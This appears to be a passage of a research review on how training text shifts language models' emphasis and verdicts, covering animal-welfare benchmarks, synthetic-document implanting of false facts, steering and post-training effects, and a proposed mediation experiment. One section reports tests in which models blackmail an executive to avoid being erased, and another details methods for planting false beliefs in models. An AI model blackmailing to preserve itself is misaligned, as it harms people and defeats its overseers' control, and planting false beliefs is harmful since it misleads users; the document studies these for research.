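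The benchmark therefore rewards both in a single score. Suppose a farmer asks how to house hens cheaply, and six criteria apply. One answer considers the hens' interests, acknowledges that they can suffer, cites research and weighs their welfare against the cost, but recommends cages. It might pass four criteria and score 67%. Another answer recommends a cage-free barn because it is easy to run, and doesn't mention the hens' welfare. It might pass only the two criteria on alternatives and recommendations and score 33%, even though its advice is better for the hens.

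A gap of 11 points could come from emphasis, from recommendations or from both. Brazilek and Dunn's test avoids this problem because both conclusions use almost the same animal-welfare vocabulary. Separate results for each ANIMA criterion would also help distinguish emphasis from recommendations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe such results for a different comparison, between training on documents and training on chats about animals. The document model did better overall, but slightly worse at mentioning harms that the question left out. Its advantage over the chat model therefore didn't come from raising animal welfare unprompted, though its advantage over the urban-density model still could have.

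The animal-welfare model's answers also showed more concern for humans than the control model's on a separate set of 15 questions, although its documents never mentioned humans. Learning only facts about animals should not have changed its answers about people, so the result suggests that the model gave more weight to welfare in general. However, the documents repeated phrases such as "sentient beings" and "welfare considerations", which also apply to people, so the model may just have learned to mention welfare more often.

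Another comparison used two sets of documents. One claimed research had shown that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest naturally develop empathy for animals. The other praised attention to animal welfare without mentioning AI. Models trained on the first set scored higher on ANIMA than those trained on the second. The claim about how AI systems typically behave seems to have added to the effect of discussing animal welfare.

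### False facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic documents to teach models false facts. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is about 350°F). For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. A language model then listed types of document that might exist in that world, proposed ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, averaging about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

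A model may repeat a claim without using it anywhere else, so Slocum and colleagues tested the depth of each implanted belief in three ways:

- **Indirect use.** They gave the model tasks that depended on the fact without stating it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Challenge.** They warned the model that its training had included something false and told it to reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.
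- **Internal activity.** They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity, and then applied it to statements of the implanted fact.

Most of the 24 facts passed most of these tests. The exceptions were mainly "egregious" facts that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. A model trained on that claim used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim explained around 60% of the variation between facts on most of the tests. A model's earlier training therefore gives it some resistance to new claims.

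The ordinary probes usually classified the implanted false claims as true. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers looked for any consistent difference between these claims and true statements. They found one for most of the claims, but not for the most plausible, such as invented events dated after the model's training data ended. A difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim, since it could also come from the unusual style of the synthetic documents.

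In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) measured how strongly a model's internal activity pointed towards words such as "false" and "wrong" while it answered. The signal was strong when they stated a false fact in the original model's prompt, but weak when they had trained the model on documents about that fact. The trained model still gave a strong signal for false facts that its documents hadn't covered, so the training had not made it accept every claim. However, the training made models worse at distinguishing real people, places and things from fictional ones.

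Slocum and colleagues also examined which features of the documents mattered. They started with documents that were vague, contradicted the invented world in places and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions and stating the claims more directly strengthened the implanted beliefs considerably, while making the documents look more realistic had much less effect. Attributing the claims to famous institutions, to invented ones or to none at all made no clear difference.

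In Druckman's experiment, by contrast, a frame's effect on people depended on its source. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also found that appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective in their animal-welfare documents. Sources may matter more when a model learns values than when it learns facts, but neither group tested this.

### Why a changed belief is persuasion

In the weighted-sum model of attitudes, a new factual belief changes an evaluation, not a weight. Suppose a bakery asks a model whether to buy a cheap oven that reaches only 400°F, and price and suitability for cakes each have a weight of 0.5. A model that has learned the usual baking temperature scores the oven +2 on price and +1 on suitability. The total is (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 1) = 1.5, so it recommends the oven. A model that has learned the false temperature still scores price at +2 but scores suitability at −3. The total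 is then (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × −3) = −0.5, so it advises against buying the oven.

Both models give each consideration the same weight, so this is persuasion. If only the emphasis had changed, the model would still report 350°F as the usual temperature but would give the oven's suitability more or less weight.

Training on documents can also change emphasis, which Slocum and colleagues measured separately. They counted how often a model mentioned the implanted subject when answering loosely related questions, whether or not it described the subject correctly. With an early version of their method, models did this far more often after training. One model, trained on a false account of how regulators approved a drug called Relyvrio, might bring up the drug when asked about careers in health policy.

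The researchers then mixed in ordinary web pages and began each synthetic document with a marker that the model did not have to predict. Mentions became much rarer, though still somewhat more common than in the original model, while belief in the false facts hardly weakened. How often a model mentions something can therefore change separately from what it believes. Here the training text mainly changed what the model concluded and only slightly changed what it raised, which is the opposite of the hypothesis.

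This is strong evidence against the hypothesis on questions of fact, but weaker evidence against it on disputed questions. The rest of a model's training text may contain little that conflicts with documents about an obscure event, but a lot that conflicts with any argument about free speech. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test beliefs about values.

### Teaching reasons to Claude

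*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its Claude models' behaviour in situations that the training text did not cover. In one test, a model with access to a company's email discovers that an executive who plans to erase the model is having an affair. The model can try to avoid this by blackmailing the executive.

The researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave, and on fictional stories about admirable AI. The rate of blackmail in a test fell from 65% to 19%. The constitution does not mention the test's scenario, and the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Many of them described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated how the AI character reached its decisions.

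This effect extended further from the training text than most of the effects in OpenAI's chat tests, possibly because the documents were different. Anthropic's largest collection, at more than 300 million tokens, was about the same size as OpenAI's, but it covered Claude's whole character instead of a fixed set of dilemmas, and it explained the principles behind good conduct. The models and the later training also differed.

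Chat transcripts provided a more direct test of whether reasons matter. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant faced temptations similar to those in the tests and never gave in. Training on these conversations reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction that led the assistant to discuss its ethics and values more. The assistant still resisted every time, but training on the new responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

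The two sets of conversations had the same verdict and differed mainly in the reasons for it. This is good evidence that changing the considerations in a training text can change a model's later verdicts. It isn't conclusive, because the added instruction may also have made the responses firmer or clearer. The conversations were also chat data, unlike most documents in a pretraining corpus.

In another set of chats, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so the assistant never had to resist a temptation itself. Training on this set worked about as well with only 3 million tokens. It also improved the model's conduct in a broader audit more than training on scenarios that closely resembled the test did.

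Two quoted examples of reasoning suggest that training on the advice chats changed how much weight a model gave to ethical objections. In one, a model acknowledged that its plan could count as blackmail, but gave priority to its assigned goal and chose blackmail. In the other, a model trained on the advice chats discussed privacy, coercion and the company's right to replace it, and accepted the shutdown. Counting mentions of ethical objections would understate this difference, because the model that chose blackmail had raised one too. Two examples can't show how common this pattern is.

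Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, so its behaviour depended partly on which character the prompt led it to play. The stories may have worked by changing the model's predictions of how AI characters in general behave.

### What the four outcome measures can distinguish

| Subject of the training text | Outcome | What it can tell apart | What it leaves mixed |
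|---|---|---|---|
| Good and bad AI | Choice between two printed actions | Which side the model takes | Changed weights and changed expectations about AI |
| Animal welfare | Average over 13 criteria | More and less attention to welfare overall | Raising animal welfare and favouring it |
| False facts | Tests of belief, with a separate count of mentions | Believing a claim and bringing it up | Real belief and very thorough imitation |
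| Claude's constitution and stories | Rate of misconduct in unfamiliar situations | Changed conduct and memorised principles | Different considerations and different conclusions from the same ones |

Only the work on false facts measured emphasis and conclusion separately, and it did not involve disputed values. Researchers could learn more from two of the other experiments without training new models. The judge for ANIMA already marks each criterion separately, so researchers could average the marks for mentioning welfare separately from the marks for favouring it. In the blackmail test, models often write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers could label the main consideration in each answer and compare how models acted when that consideration was the same. They could not do this with the two-option test, because its answers are single letters.

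## What post-training does to emphasis and to stance

Few people ever use a base model. They use assistants, so a change in pretraining text affects what they read only if it survives post-training. The hypothesis that pretraining text changes emphasis more than verdicts may be easier to defend for assistants than for base models, by the following argument:

1. Pretraining text shapes both the considerations a model raises and the sides it takes.
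2. Post-training teaches a model to answer disputed questions with a balanced account or with the same fixed verdict every time.
3. Post-training controls less closely which considerations appear in those answers.
4. What survives of pretraining in an assistant therefore shows mainly as emphasis.

Suppose a base model supports the rally permit in 62% of its answers and leads with public order in 30%. A copy trained further on stories about disorder supports the permit in 44% and leads with public order in 60%. Post-training then teaches both models to set out the arguments without taking a side. If that training doesn't address which argument comes first, the copy may still lead with public order twice as often.

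The argument is plausible because it is much easier for a developer to write a rule against taking sides, and check answers against it, than to write a rule for how much space each point deserves in every dispute. But even if the argument is right, the added stories did change the base model's verdicts, and post-training only hid the change.

Experiments with political text and false facts support the claim that training text shapes what a model concludes as well as what it emphasises. The rest of the argument depends on what post-training does.

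### Steering a model before and after post-training

*The Neutral Mask* compares the base model of Llama 3.1 8B with the assistant that Meta made from it. Both completed 84 unfinished sentences on subjects ranging from abortion to cooking steak. The base model often took a side on political subjects, though not always the same side. It wrote that abortion access is "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All, a plan for public health insurance, would be "a disaster for the American people". The assistant listed arguments for and against abortion access and described Medicare for All neutrally.

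The study then *steered* both versions, which means it altered the thousands of numbers that make up a model's internal activity while the model was writing. Some patterns in these numbers tend to accompany particular kinds of text. The study used tweets by members of the US Congress to identify one pattern typical of attacks on President Biden and another typical of progressive advocacy. It added these and other patterns to the models' activity at several strengths.

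The base model called the federal government's diversity programmes "a joke" with the anti-Biden pattern and a "moral imperative" with the progressive one. The assistant described them neutrally both times. With the anti-Biden pattern, it wrote that they aim for a workplace that respects everyone's differences, and with the progressive one, that they address historical barriers facing marginalised groups. The same internal change altered the base model's verdict but only the assistant's emphasis, as the argument predicts.

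The evidence that the assistant stayed balanced is better than the evidence that its emphasis changed. It stayed balanced across 12 prompts and six steering directions. The study describes the difference between the assistant's answers as a "subtle framing shift" but doesn't count how often such shifts occurred, and two unsteered answers might differ as much by chance.

The same assistant did change sides in a related study, *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), which steered it along a single direction that separates Republican tweets from Democratic ones. The assistant praised Medicare for All as more equitable when steered toward the Democratic side and predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered toward the Republican side. *The Neutral Mask* also used this direction, as a control, but reports balanced text.

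The conflict might come from the strength of the push, which the two studies measure on different scales, or from the format of the prompts. In Tam's examples, the assistant usually continues the unfinished sentence as a base model would, whereas in *The Neutral Mask* it mostly begins a new reply. Even when Tam removed the partisan direction, the assistant wrote that Medicare for All would be "a step back for patient care". Post-training may therefore teach balance mainly for replies to users and have less effect on how the model continues other text.

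How balanced a model's answers are also depends on the question. *The Neutral Mask* points out that a questionnaire offering only "agree" and "disagree" doesn't allow a balanced answer. A model can keep a stance that its ordinary answers don't reveal, as Muse Glimmer 30B did in Pradhan and colleagues' tests.

Results from one small 2024 model can show that post-training is able to produce balance, but not that it usually does. Meta post-trained Llama 3.1 on examples and preferences, without the reinforcement learning that many newer assistants receive. Another developer might want a distinctive editorial voice and train its assistant to take sides. Steering is also an imperfect substitute for different pretraining text, because it alters a finished assistant. Different text would alter the model before post-training, which could then correct or reinforce the difference.

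### Topics that post-training promotes and suppresses

Post-training can greatly change which subjects appear in a model's output. Peter and colleagues counted the climate solutions mentioned by base and post-trained models from eight families, made by six developers. After post-training, renewable energy appeared far more often, while alternative economic systems and social or political change appeared less often. In Gemma 2 9B's output, for example, the proposed solutions changed from a social transformation and a just transition to renewable energy and carbon capture.

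The researchers repeated the test with questions about poverty and homelessness. They report each effect as a *log-odds ratio*, the change in a topic's log-odds. The last column below applies some of these effects to a topic that initially appears in 20% of answers, a figure invented for the example.

| Topic | Log-odds ratio | Odds multiplied by | 20% of answers becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | +3.8 | 45 | 92% |
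| Universal basic income | +3.3 | 27 | 87% |
| Reskilling | +2.4 | 11 | 73% |
| Reform of landlord laws | −3.1 | 0.045 | 1.1% |
| Pension reform | −3.3 | 0.037 | 0.9% |

The ratio of 3.8 for renewable energy multiplies the odds by about 45, but in this example the probability by only 4.6. The two factors are similar only for topics that almost never appear at first.

All the effects in the table come from comparing small base models with large post-trained ones, so model size may explain part of them. Renewable energy also came up more often in post-trained models close in size to the base models, but the increase was smaller.

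The base and post-trained models may also have answered differently in part because their prompts differed. The post-trained models received a direct instruction to describe the best solution in a sentence. The base models received an opening to continue, "If I had to describe", followed by the same request in the first person. That wording may have led them to imitate opinion writers, who are probably more likely than a reference work to call for a new economic system. The word "concrete" was also ambiguous. When the prompt asked for the best concrete solution to survive climate change, the post-trained OLMo 3 recommended a building made of reinforced concrete.

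These problems make the exact figures unreliable, but they probably can't account for such large changes across so many models. Post-training seems to set much of a model's emphasis, which counts against the claim that it mainly controls verdicts. *The Neutral Mask* also argues that developers instil framing decisions, such as whether to lead with rights or with risks, during post-training.

A defender of the argument could reply that these are verdicts, since the prompts are requests for a recommendation. If so, the results support the claim that post-training teaches fixed verdicts and show little about emphasis.

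Differences in emphasis from pretraining could also survive such a strong effect of post-training, but they would be hard to see. Suppose one copy of a base model mentions renewable energy in 20% of its answers and another, trained on different text, in 40%. If post-training adds 3.8 to the log-odds of both, the figures become 92% and 97%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5, though the difference in log-odds is unchanged. Differences should remain more visible on topics that post-training neither promotes nor suppresses strongly. Peter and colleagues did not compare copies trained on different text, so they could not measure how much of such a gap survives.

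Nuclear energy came up less often after post-training in the eight families, but it came up much more often in the low-cost models from leading developers that the researchers also tested, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano. Their developers may have post-trained them differently or pretrained them on different text, but the researchers couldn't tell which without access to the base models.

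### ClimateGPT and its confounds

ClimateGPT, a specialised assistant, kept a mix of topics closer to that of the base models. It also gave the most varied answers of any post-trained model in the study, although it, too, rarely mentioned alternative economic systems. The emphasis it learned from climate text might seem to have survived post-training, as the argument predicts.

Thulke, Gao and colleagues (2024) made ClimateGPT by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 on 4.2 billion tokens about climate change, including scientific papers and reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They filtered out sources on unrelated subjects, such as politics and crime, to limit the number of opinion pieces. A corpus like this should be better suited to changing what the model emphasises than what it concludes.

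But their post-training was unusual too. They worked with climate scientists to write example answers, and designed the model to cover natural science, economics and social effects. A model trained to discuss all three should mention a wide range of solutions whatever its pretraining text contained. They also describe no training on preferences or rewards, which may be the stage that most narrows other assistants' answers.

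Llama 2 is also older than the Llama 3 models that Peter and colleagues used, and they did not test its base version. ClimateGPT's resemblance to base models could therefore come from its climate text, its example answers, its lighter post-training or the older model it was built on. A researcher could isolate the effect of the climate text by giving Llama 2 the same post-training without the 4.2 billion tokens and counting the topics again.

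### Verdicts that survive post-training

If post-training removed the effects of pretraining text on verdicts, models pretrained on different text should reach similar verdicts afterwards. Tice and colleagues tested this by giving their models trained on stories of good and bad AI the same post-training, which used about 2.15 million example conversations followed by more than 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action on questions with matching documents, without an added instruction to be helpful and honest.

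| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% |
| Positive documents throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Positive documents only at the end | 1% | 15% |
| Negative documents throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Negative documents only at the end | 74% | 46% |

Including positive documents throughout training lowered the score by 36 percentage points before post-training and 22 points after. About 60% of the effect on verdicts remained, which counts against the argument's conclusion.

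When the researchers included negative documents throughout training, the resulting model chose the bad action more often than the unfiltered model before post-training, but less often after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on many examples of bad behaviour may lead a model to represent it more distinctly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. If so, testing only the base model can give the wrong direction for the lasting effect.

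Adding positive documents only in a short extra stage after midtraining had the largest effect on the base model, but much of that effect disappeared after post-training. The model trained on positive documents throughout then did slightly better than the one that saw them only in the extra stage. Experiments that rely on continued pretraining may therefore overestimate how much of an effect would last.

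The post-training in this experiment didn't target the test's dilemmas, since its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users rather than AI systems that deceive their developers or seek power. The result therefore shows that verdicts can survive post-training that doesn't address them directly. Training a model to give balanced answers about rallies might remove much more of pretraining's effect on that subject. The experiment also used no reinforcement learning, so these effects might not survive the longer post-training that commercial assistants receive.

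Ceron and colleagues asked several versions of OLMo 3, released from different stages of its training, whether they agreed with political statements. The base model and all three post-trained versions leaned the same way, differing only in how strongly. The base model had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight policy issues, partly because base models follow questionnaires poorly. Post-training did not make OLMo 3 neutral, at least on this test.

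It is less clear that these stances survived from pretraining, because post-training could have taught them again. Only about 2.5% of the post-training documents were politically left- or right-leaning, compared with 5.4% in the pretraining corpora. But left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 6.3 to one in the example conversations and 4.5 to one in the preference data, compared with at most 2.6 to one in the pretraining corpora. On five of the eight issues, the example conversations also favoured the same side as the pretraining corpora, but more strongly.

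Both stages therefore pushed OLMo 3 in the same direction, and a model that retained none of its pretraining stances might have ended up with similar ones after post-training. Separating the effects of the two stages would require post-training text that leans the other way or contains no politics. OLMo 3 was the only model family in the study with data from every stage.

### Helpfulness training and concern for animals

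Post-training can weaken the effect of earlier training even when the post-training examples are about unrelated subjects. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 8B model already trained on 3,000 synthetic documents about compassion for animals, a method they took from Brazilek and Tidmarsh. They trained one copy on 5,000 examples of general help, such as answering questions and summarising texts, and another on 5,000 coding examples. They then tested the models on the 30 English questions in ANIMA, the animal-welfare benchmark.

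The model scored 60.2% before this training, 35.7% after the general examples and 65.2% after the coding examples. The small rise after coding could be due to chance. All the examples were in English, but the general examples also lowered the score on questions in other languages, from 38.6% to 22.9%.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of the earlier training more, and with fewer examples. After training on 1,500 prompts, the score was 15.4% for the model trained on general help and 30.3% for the one trained on coding. Training on coding therefore didn't preserve the earlier training under this method. The two versions aren't fully comparable, though, because they used different reward models.

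Seawell and colleagues suggest that general helpfulness overlaps more with moral questions inside the model, so training on it interferes more with what the model learned about animals. They did not measure this overlap, and a simpler explanation is the quality of the general examples, which include errors and careless answers. After training on them, the model's score on the benchmark's control questions also fell from 56% to 22%, which suggests that its answers got worse in general.

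Much of what the researchers describe as a loss of values may be a loss of emphasis. In one question, an Australian farmer asks about options for managing several hundred wild horses that are damaging the land. The model trained on general examples scored 0% for an answer that recommended culling and fencing, and explained permits and costs. The model trained on coding examples scored 100% for an answer that called culling perhaps the most effective way to reduce numbers quickly, but also mentioned ethical concerns, fertility control and rehoming.

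Both answers present culling as an effective option, so the difference in score comes mainly from the considerations and alternatives that the coding model added. The score for acknowledging that animals are sentient fell from 83% to 33% after general training, one of the two largest falls on any criterion. Answers earn credit on that criterion for raising the consideration, whichever side they take. If these cases are typical, post-training removed an emphasis the model had learned from earlier text and may have changed its advice much less, which is the opposite of what the argument for assistants predicts.

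## An experiment that could separate emphasis from stance

Most of the experiments described so far changed a model's training text and then measured either the considerations it raised or the verdicts it reached, or used a score that mixed the two. To separate emphasis from stance on a disputed question, researchers would have to control both how often the added text mentions a consideration and whether it takes a side, then measure considerations and verdicts in the same answers. The experiment proposed below would do this, and all of its results are invented.

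### Six sets of added text

The researchers make many copies of an open base model with about 8 billion parameters. They train each copy further on 10,000 passages of about 200 words, mixed with the same amount of ordinary web text. The passages total roughly 2.7 million tokens, slightly less than the amount of scripted news that made Llama 2's answers more favourable to China.

Most of the passages are about towns deciding whether to permit controversial rallies. Public order is the main subject of either 30% or 90% of them, and free speech is the main subject of the rest. Each passage discusses its subject without saying which decision it supports. The last sentence either sets out the options ("The council can grant the permit or refuse it") or endorses a verdict ("The council should refuse the permit, not grant it"). Combining the two percentages with the two kinds of ending gives the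 first four sets in the table, and the last two sets are further controls.

| Set | Public order is the main subject | Last sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 30% of passages | Takes no side |
| More mentions | 90% | Takes no side |
| Endorsement | 30% | Endorses refusal |
| Both | 90% | Endorses refusal |
| Balanced | 30% | Endorses refusal in half, the permit in half |
| Unrelated | None (the passages are about railways) | Takes no side |

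Comparing the neutral and unrelated sets shows how any text about rallies affects the answers. Text that states verdicts may make a model more likely to take a side, whichever side that is, so the experiment includes a balanced set. Comparing the balanced set with the endorsement set isolates the effect of endorsing refusal.

New information would count as persuasion, so every passage about rallies draws on the same set of facts, which the base model can already state when asked. Repetition could still change the model's beliefs: if most passages reported fighting, the model might conclude that rallies usually turn violent. The passages should therefore discuss policing without reporting disorder, and the researchers should ask each copy of the model, before and after training, how often such rallies end in violence. If the estimate rises for the copy trained on the more-mentions set, the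 text has changed a belief as well as an emphasis.

All passages have the same length, and both kinds of last sentence contain the words "grant", "refuse" and "permit". The researchers can't match vocabulary between the neutral and more-mentions sets in the same way, because the experiment deliberately varies how often they mention public order.

### Outcomes and predictions

Each copy answers the rally question 400 times, ten times in each of 40 wordings. For each answer, a judge model labels every consideration as asserted, dismissed or absent, as Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan did. It also records the share of the answer's words given to each consideration. A second judge, which does not receive these labels, records whether the answer supports the permit, opposes it or takes no side.

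The copies also take a forced-choice test with matched vocabulary, like Brazilek and Dunn's. The conclusion in favour of the permit has the blunter phrasing in half of the items, and the conclusion against it does in the other half. Half of the items also ask whether the town should refuse the permit, while the rest ask whether it should grant the permit.

The researchers run all these tests before the extra training, after it, and after giving every copy the same post-training. The forced choice matters most in the last round, because many assistants avoid taking sides in open answers.

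The predictions start from the same invented model as the decomposition example. It leads with public order in 30% of its answers. It supports the permit in 20% of those answers and 80% of the rest, or 62% overall. Each cell below gives the percentage of answers that lead with public order, then the percentage that support the permit.

| Set | If only emphasis changes | If verdicts change directly | If verdicts change because considerations do |
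|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 30 / 62 | 30 / 62 | 30 / 62 |
| Neutral | 30 / 62 | 30 / 62 | 30 / 62 |
| Balanced | 30 / 62 | 30 / 62 | 30 / 62 |
| More mentions | 60 / 62 | 60 / 62 | 60 / 44 |
| Endorsement | 30 / 62 | 30 / 44 | 30 / 62 |
| Both | 60 / 62 | 60 / 44 | 60 / 44 |

The figure of 44 in the more-mentions row assumes that the model draws the same conclusions from each consideration as before. For support to stay at 62% in that row, the model would have to support the permit in half of the answers that lead with public order, up from a fifth. It would then be mentioning public order more often without treating it as a reason to refuse.

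Actual results will probably fall between the columns. A drop of a few points in support would still be consistent with the hypothesis if the share of answers that lead with public order rose by 30 points. A large effect in the endorsement set wouldn't refute the hypothesis for ordinary news either, because every passage in that set endorses a verdict and few news reports do.

The last row can't distinguish between the two accounts in which verdicts change, and much real writing resembles that row because it both stresses a consideration and takes a side. The more-mentions row is also ambiguous. If support fell to 44%, the cause might be that the model now raises public order more often, which counts against the permit. But the text might instead have led the model to imitate police officials more often, and the extra mentions would then accompany the change in verdicts without causing it.

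### Why measured considerations can mislead

Social scientists meet the same problem in *mediation analysis*, which divides the effect of a treatment into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the *mediator*, and a part that does not. Here the treatment is the added text, the mediator is the consideration an answer opens with, and the outcome is the verdict. Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, define the two parts as follows:

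indirect effect = Y(*t*, M(1)) − Y(*t*, M(0))

direct effect = Y(1, M(*t*)) − Y(0, M(*t*))

Y(*t*, *m*) is the outcome when the treatment (the text) is *t* and the mediator (the consideration) is *m*. M(1) and M(0) are the mediator's values with and without the treatment. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome when the consideration changes and the text stays constant, and the direct effect is the change when the text changes and the consideration stays constant.

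Both definitions include combinations that an ordinary experiment never produces. For example, Y(1, M(0)) is the opinion of someone who has read a story about disorder but has in mind only what they would have thought of without it. Researchers usually estimate such quantities by measuring the mediator and assuming *sequential ignorability*, which means that the treatment is random and that the mediator is as good as random among people with the same treatment and measured background. Randomly assigning news stories guarantees only the first part of this assumption.

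Imai and colleagues illustrate the risk with an experiment on immigration news by Brader, Valentino and Suhay. A story that stressed the costs of immigration and pictured a Latino immigrant made readers 19.5 percentage points more likely to want less immigration. Under sequential ignorability, 10.5 of these points, or 54%, came from increased anxiety. But a fearful temperament may make some people both quicker to feel anxious and more opposed to immigration. If such a trait produced a correlation of 0.43 between the unexplained parts of anxiety and opinion, the true effect through anxiety would be zero. The corresponding correlation for the Klan rally experiment by Nelson and colleagues is 0.48, so that experiment's evidence about how the stories changed tolerance is slightly more robust, but it depends on the same untestable assumption.

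An obvious remedy is a second experiment that sets the mediator directly. Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, consider this an improvement but warn that experiments can't rule out every threat to inference about mediators. One difficulty is that average effects don't combine as one would expect. The table adapts a numerical example from Imai and colleagues to ten invented newspaper readers.

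| Readers | Story's effect on thinking of public order | Effect of that thought on support for the rally | Story's effect on support through that thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Start to think of it (+1) | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | Never think of it (0) | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | Always think of it (0) | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | Stops thinking of it (−1) | −1 | +1 |
| Average | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

The story reduces support for the rally by changing how much people think of public order, because the readers whose thoughts it changes are mostly not the ones whom public order makes more favourable. Separate experiments would suggest the opposite, since one would show that the story makes people think of public order more, and another that thinking of public order makes people more favourable to the rally on average.

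### Swapping the openings of answers

*Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) describes a *crossover design* that avoids this problem. Each participant first receives one treatment while the researchers record the mediator and the outcome. The participant then receives the other treatment, with the mediator held at its value from the first round. This produces the missing combination for the same person, provided that nothing carries over between rounds. That condition is hard to meet because people remember what they have read.

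Language models meet this requirement easily, because the researchers can keep both versions of a model and start a new conversation for every answer. They take the first two sentences of an answer from a copy trained on the neutral set and have a copy trained on the "both" set finish it. Then they swap the two copies' roles and repeat the process. Each opening must end before the answer states a verdict.

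Suppose that training on the "both" set has doubled the share of answers that open with public order to 60%, and has also lowered support for the permit in answers that open with free speech from 80% to 60%. The swap then gives these levels of support:

| | Openings from the neutral copy | Openings from the "both" copy |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral copy finishes | 62% | 44% |
| "Both" copy finishes | 48% | 36% |

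Support falls by 26 points, from 62% to 36%. Changing the openings lowers it by 18 points when the neutral copy finishes the answers and by 12 when the other copy does, an average of 15. The direct effect is the drop from changing the copy while keeping the openings, which is 14 or 8 points depending on which openings are kept, an average of 11.

The decomposition formula would also give 15 and 11, but it would attribute an effect to emphasis even if the model's verdict determined its reasons. The swap can detect that case because, if the openings had no influence, the "both" copy would support the permit in 36% of its answers with either opening.

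The swap works because a language model's internal activity depends only on its parameters and the text so far, so the same opening has the same effect whether the model wrote it or a researcher supplied it. Reducing openings to a label such as "public order" introduces confounding, because two openings with the same label can differ in tone, detail and apparent author. Swapping whole openings preserves those differences, but the 15 points then measure the effect of everything in the openings, including any wording that sounds like a police official. To reduce this problem, the researchers could also start every answer with one plain sentence about public order, then repeat the test with one about free speech.

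A simpler intervention is to put the same list of considerations in every prompt and ask for a decision. If the neutral and more-mentions copies then reach the same verdicts, the earlier difference probably came from which considerations they raised unprompted. A remaining gap would be harder to interpret. The copies could be giving the considerations different weight, as participants in the Klan experiments did, which is still a difference in emphasis, or a verdict could have been learned directly. Asking each copy to explain its choice would help only if the explanation reflected how it decided.

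### Supplied text and a model's own text

Any experiment that sets a mediator assumes *consistency*, meaning that a value of the mediator has the same effect whether it arises naturally or the researcher imposes it. Imai and colleagues give the example of a writing task meant to make people anxious, which may also stir other emotions that affect their opinions. With language models, the assumption may fail if the researcher supplies an opening that the model would hardly ever write.

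*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that post-trained models process their own answers differently from other models' answers. The researchers measured *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it is confident. The post-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B was more confident when processing its own answers than other models' answers to the same prompts, while the base version showed almost no difference. In OLMo 3 32B, the difference was absent in the base model, appeared in the first stage of post-training and grew later. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters.

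This gap can affect what a model writes next. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text into models' answers to harmless questions about preferences, such as which kind of video game they would choose. Some models could tell that the text was not theirs, and some returned to their usual choice without mentioning it. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models recognised the text as foreign, while an uncharacteristic preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual choice.

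Such drift would make the rally experiment's results hard to interpret. If a copy opposes the permit even after a free-speech opening, it may have learned a conclusion that doesn't depend on its reasons, which would be a true direct effect. Or it may be reacting to an opening unlike what it would normally write.

*Thought Branches* (2025) offers a partial remedy. It used scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or expose wrongdoing, and compared handwritten sentences inserted into the model's reasoning with sentences of the same meaning that the model had generated at that point. The handwritten sentences had almost no effect on what the model did, while the model's own had larger and more consistent effects. A researcher who used only handwritten openings could therefore wrongly conclude that considerations don't influence verdicts.

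Openings borrowed from a sibling copy should cause fewer problems than handwritten ones, since the two copies differ by only a few million tokens of training. The researchers can check this by calculating the probability the receiving copy assigns to each borrowed opening, and they can leave out the least likely ones. They should also swap openings between two copies trained on the same set with different random seeds. If that changes verdicts, borrowing itself has an effect, and they would have to account for it in the main comparison. The results should be most reliable before post-training, so the researchers should be more cautious about a gap that appears only afterwards.

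### Training seeds and sample size

A *training seed* fixes the random parts of training, such as the order of the passages. Two copies trained on the same text with different seeds will give somewhat different answers. All of one copy's answers come from a single training run, so the number of runs matters more than the number of answers.

Brazilek and Dunn found that training on moral vocabulary raised Mistral's preference score by an average of 0.073 over five seeds (p = 0.049). These figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.06 between seeds, nearly as large as the average effect.

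For the rally experiment, suppose that support for the permit has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between seeds. With 400 answers per copy, chance in sampling adds a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, treating the answers as independent. The combined standard deviation is √(6² + 2.4²) ≈ 6.5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two sets at the usual 5% significance level, the number of seeds per set is approximately

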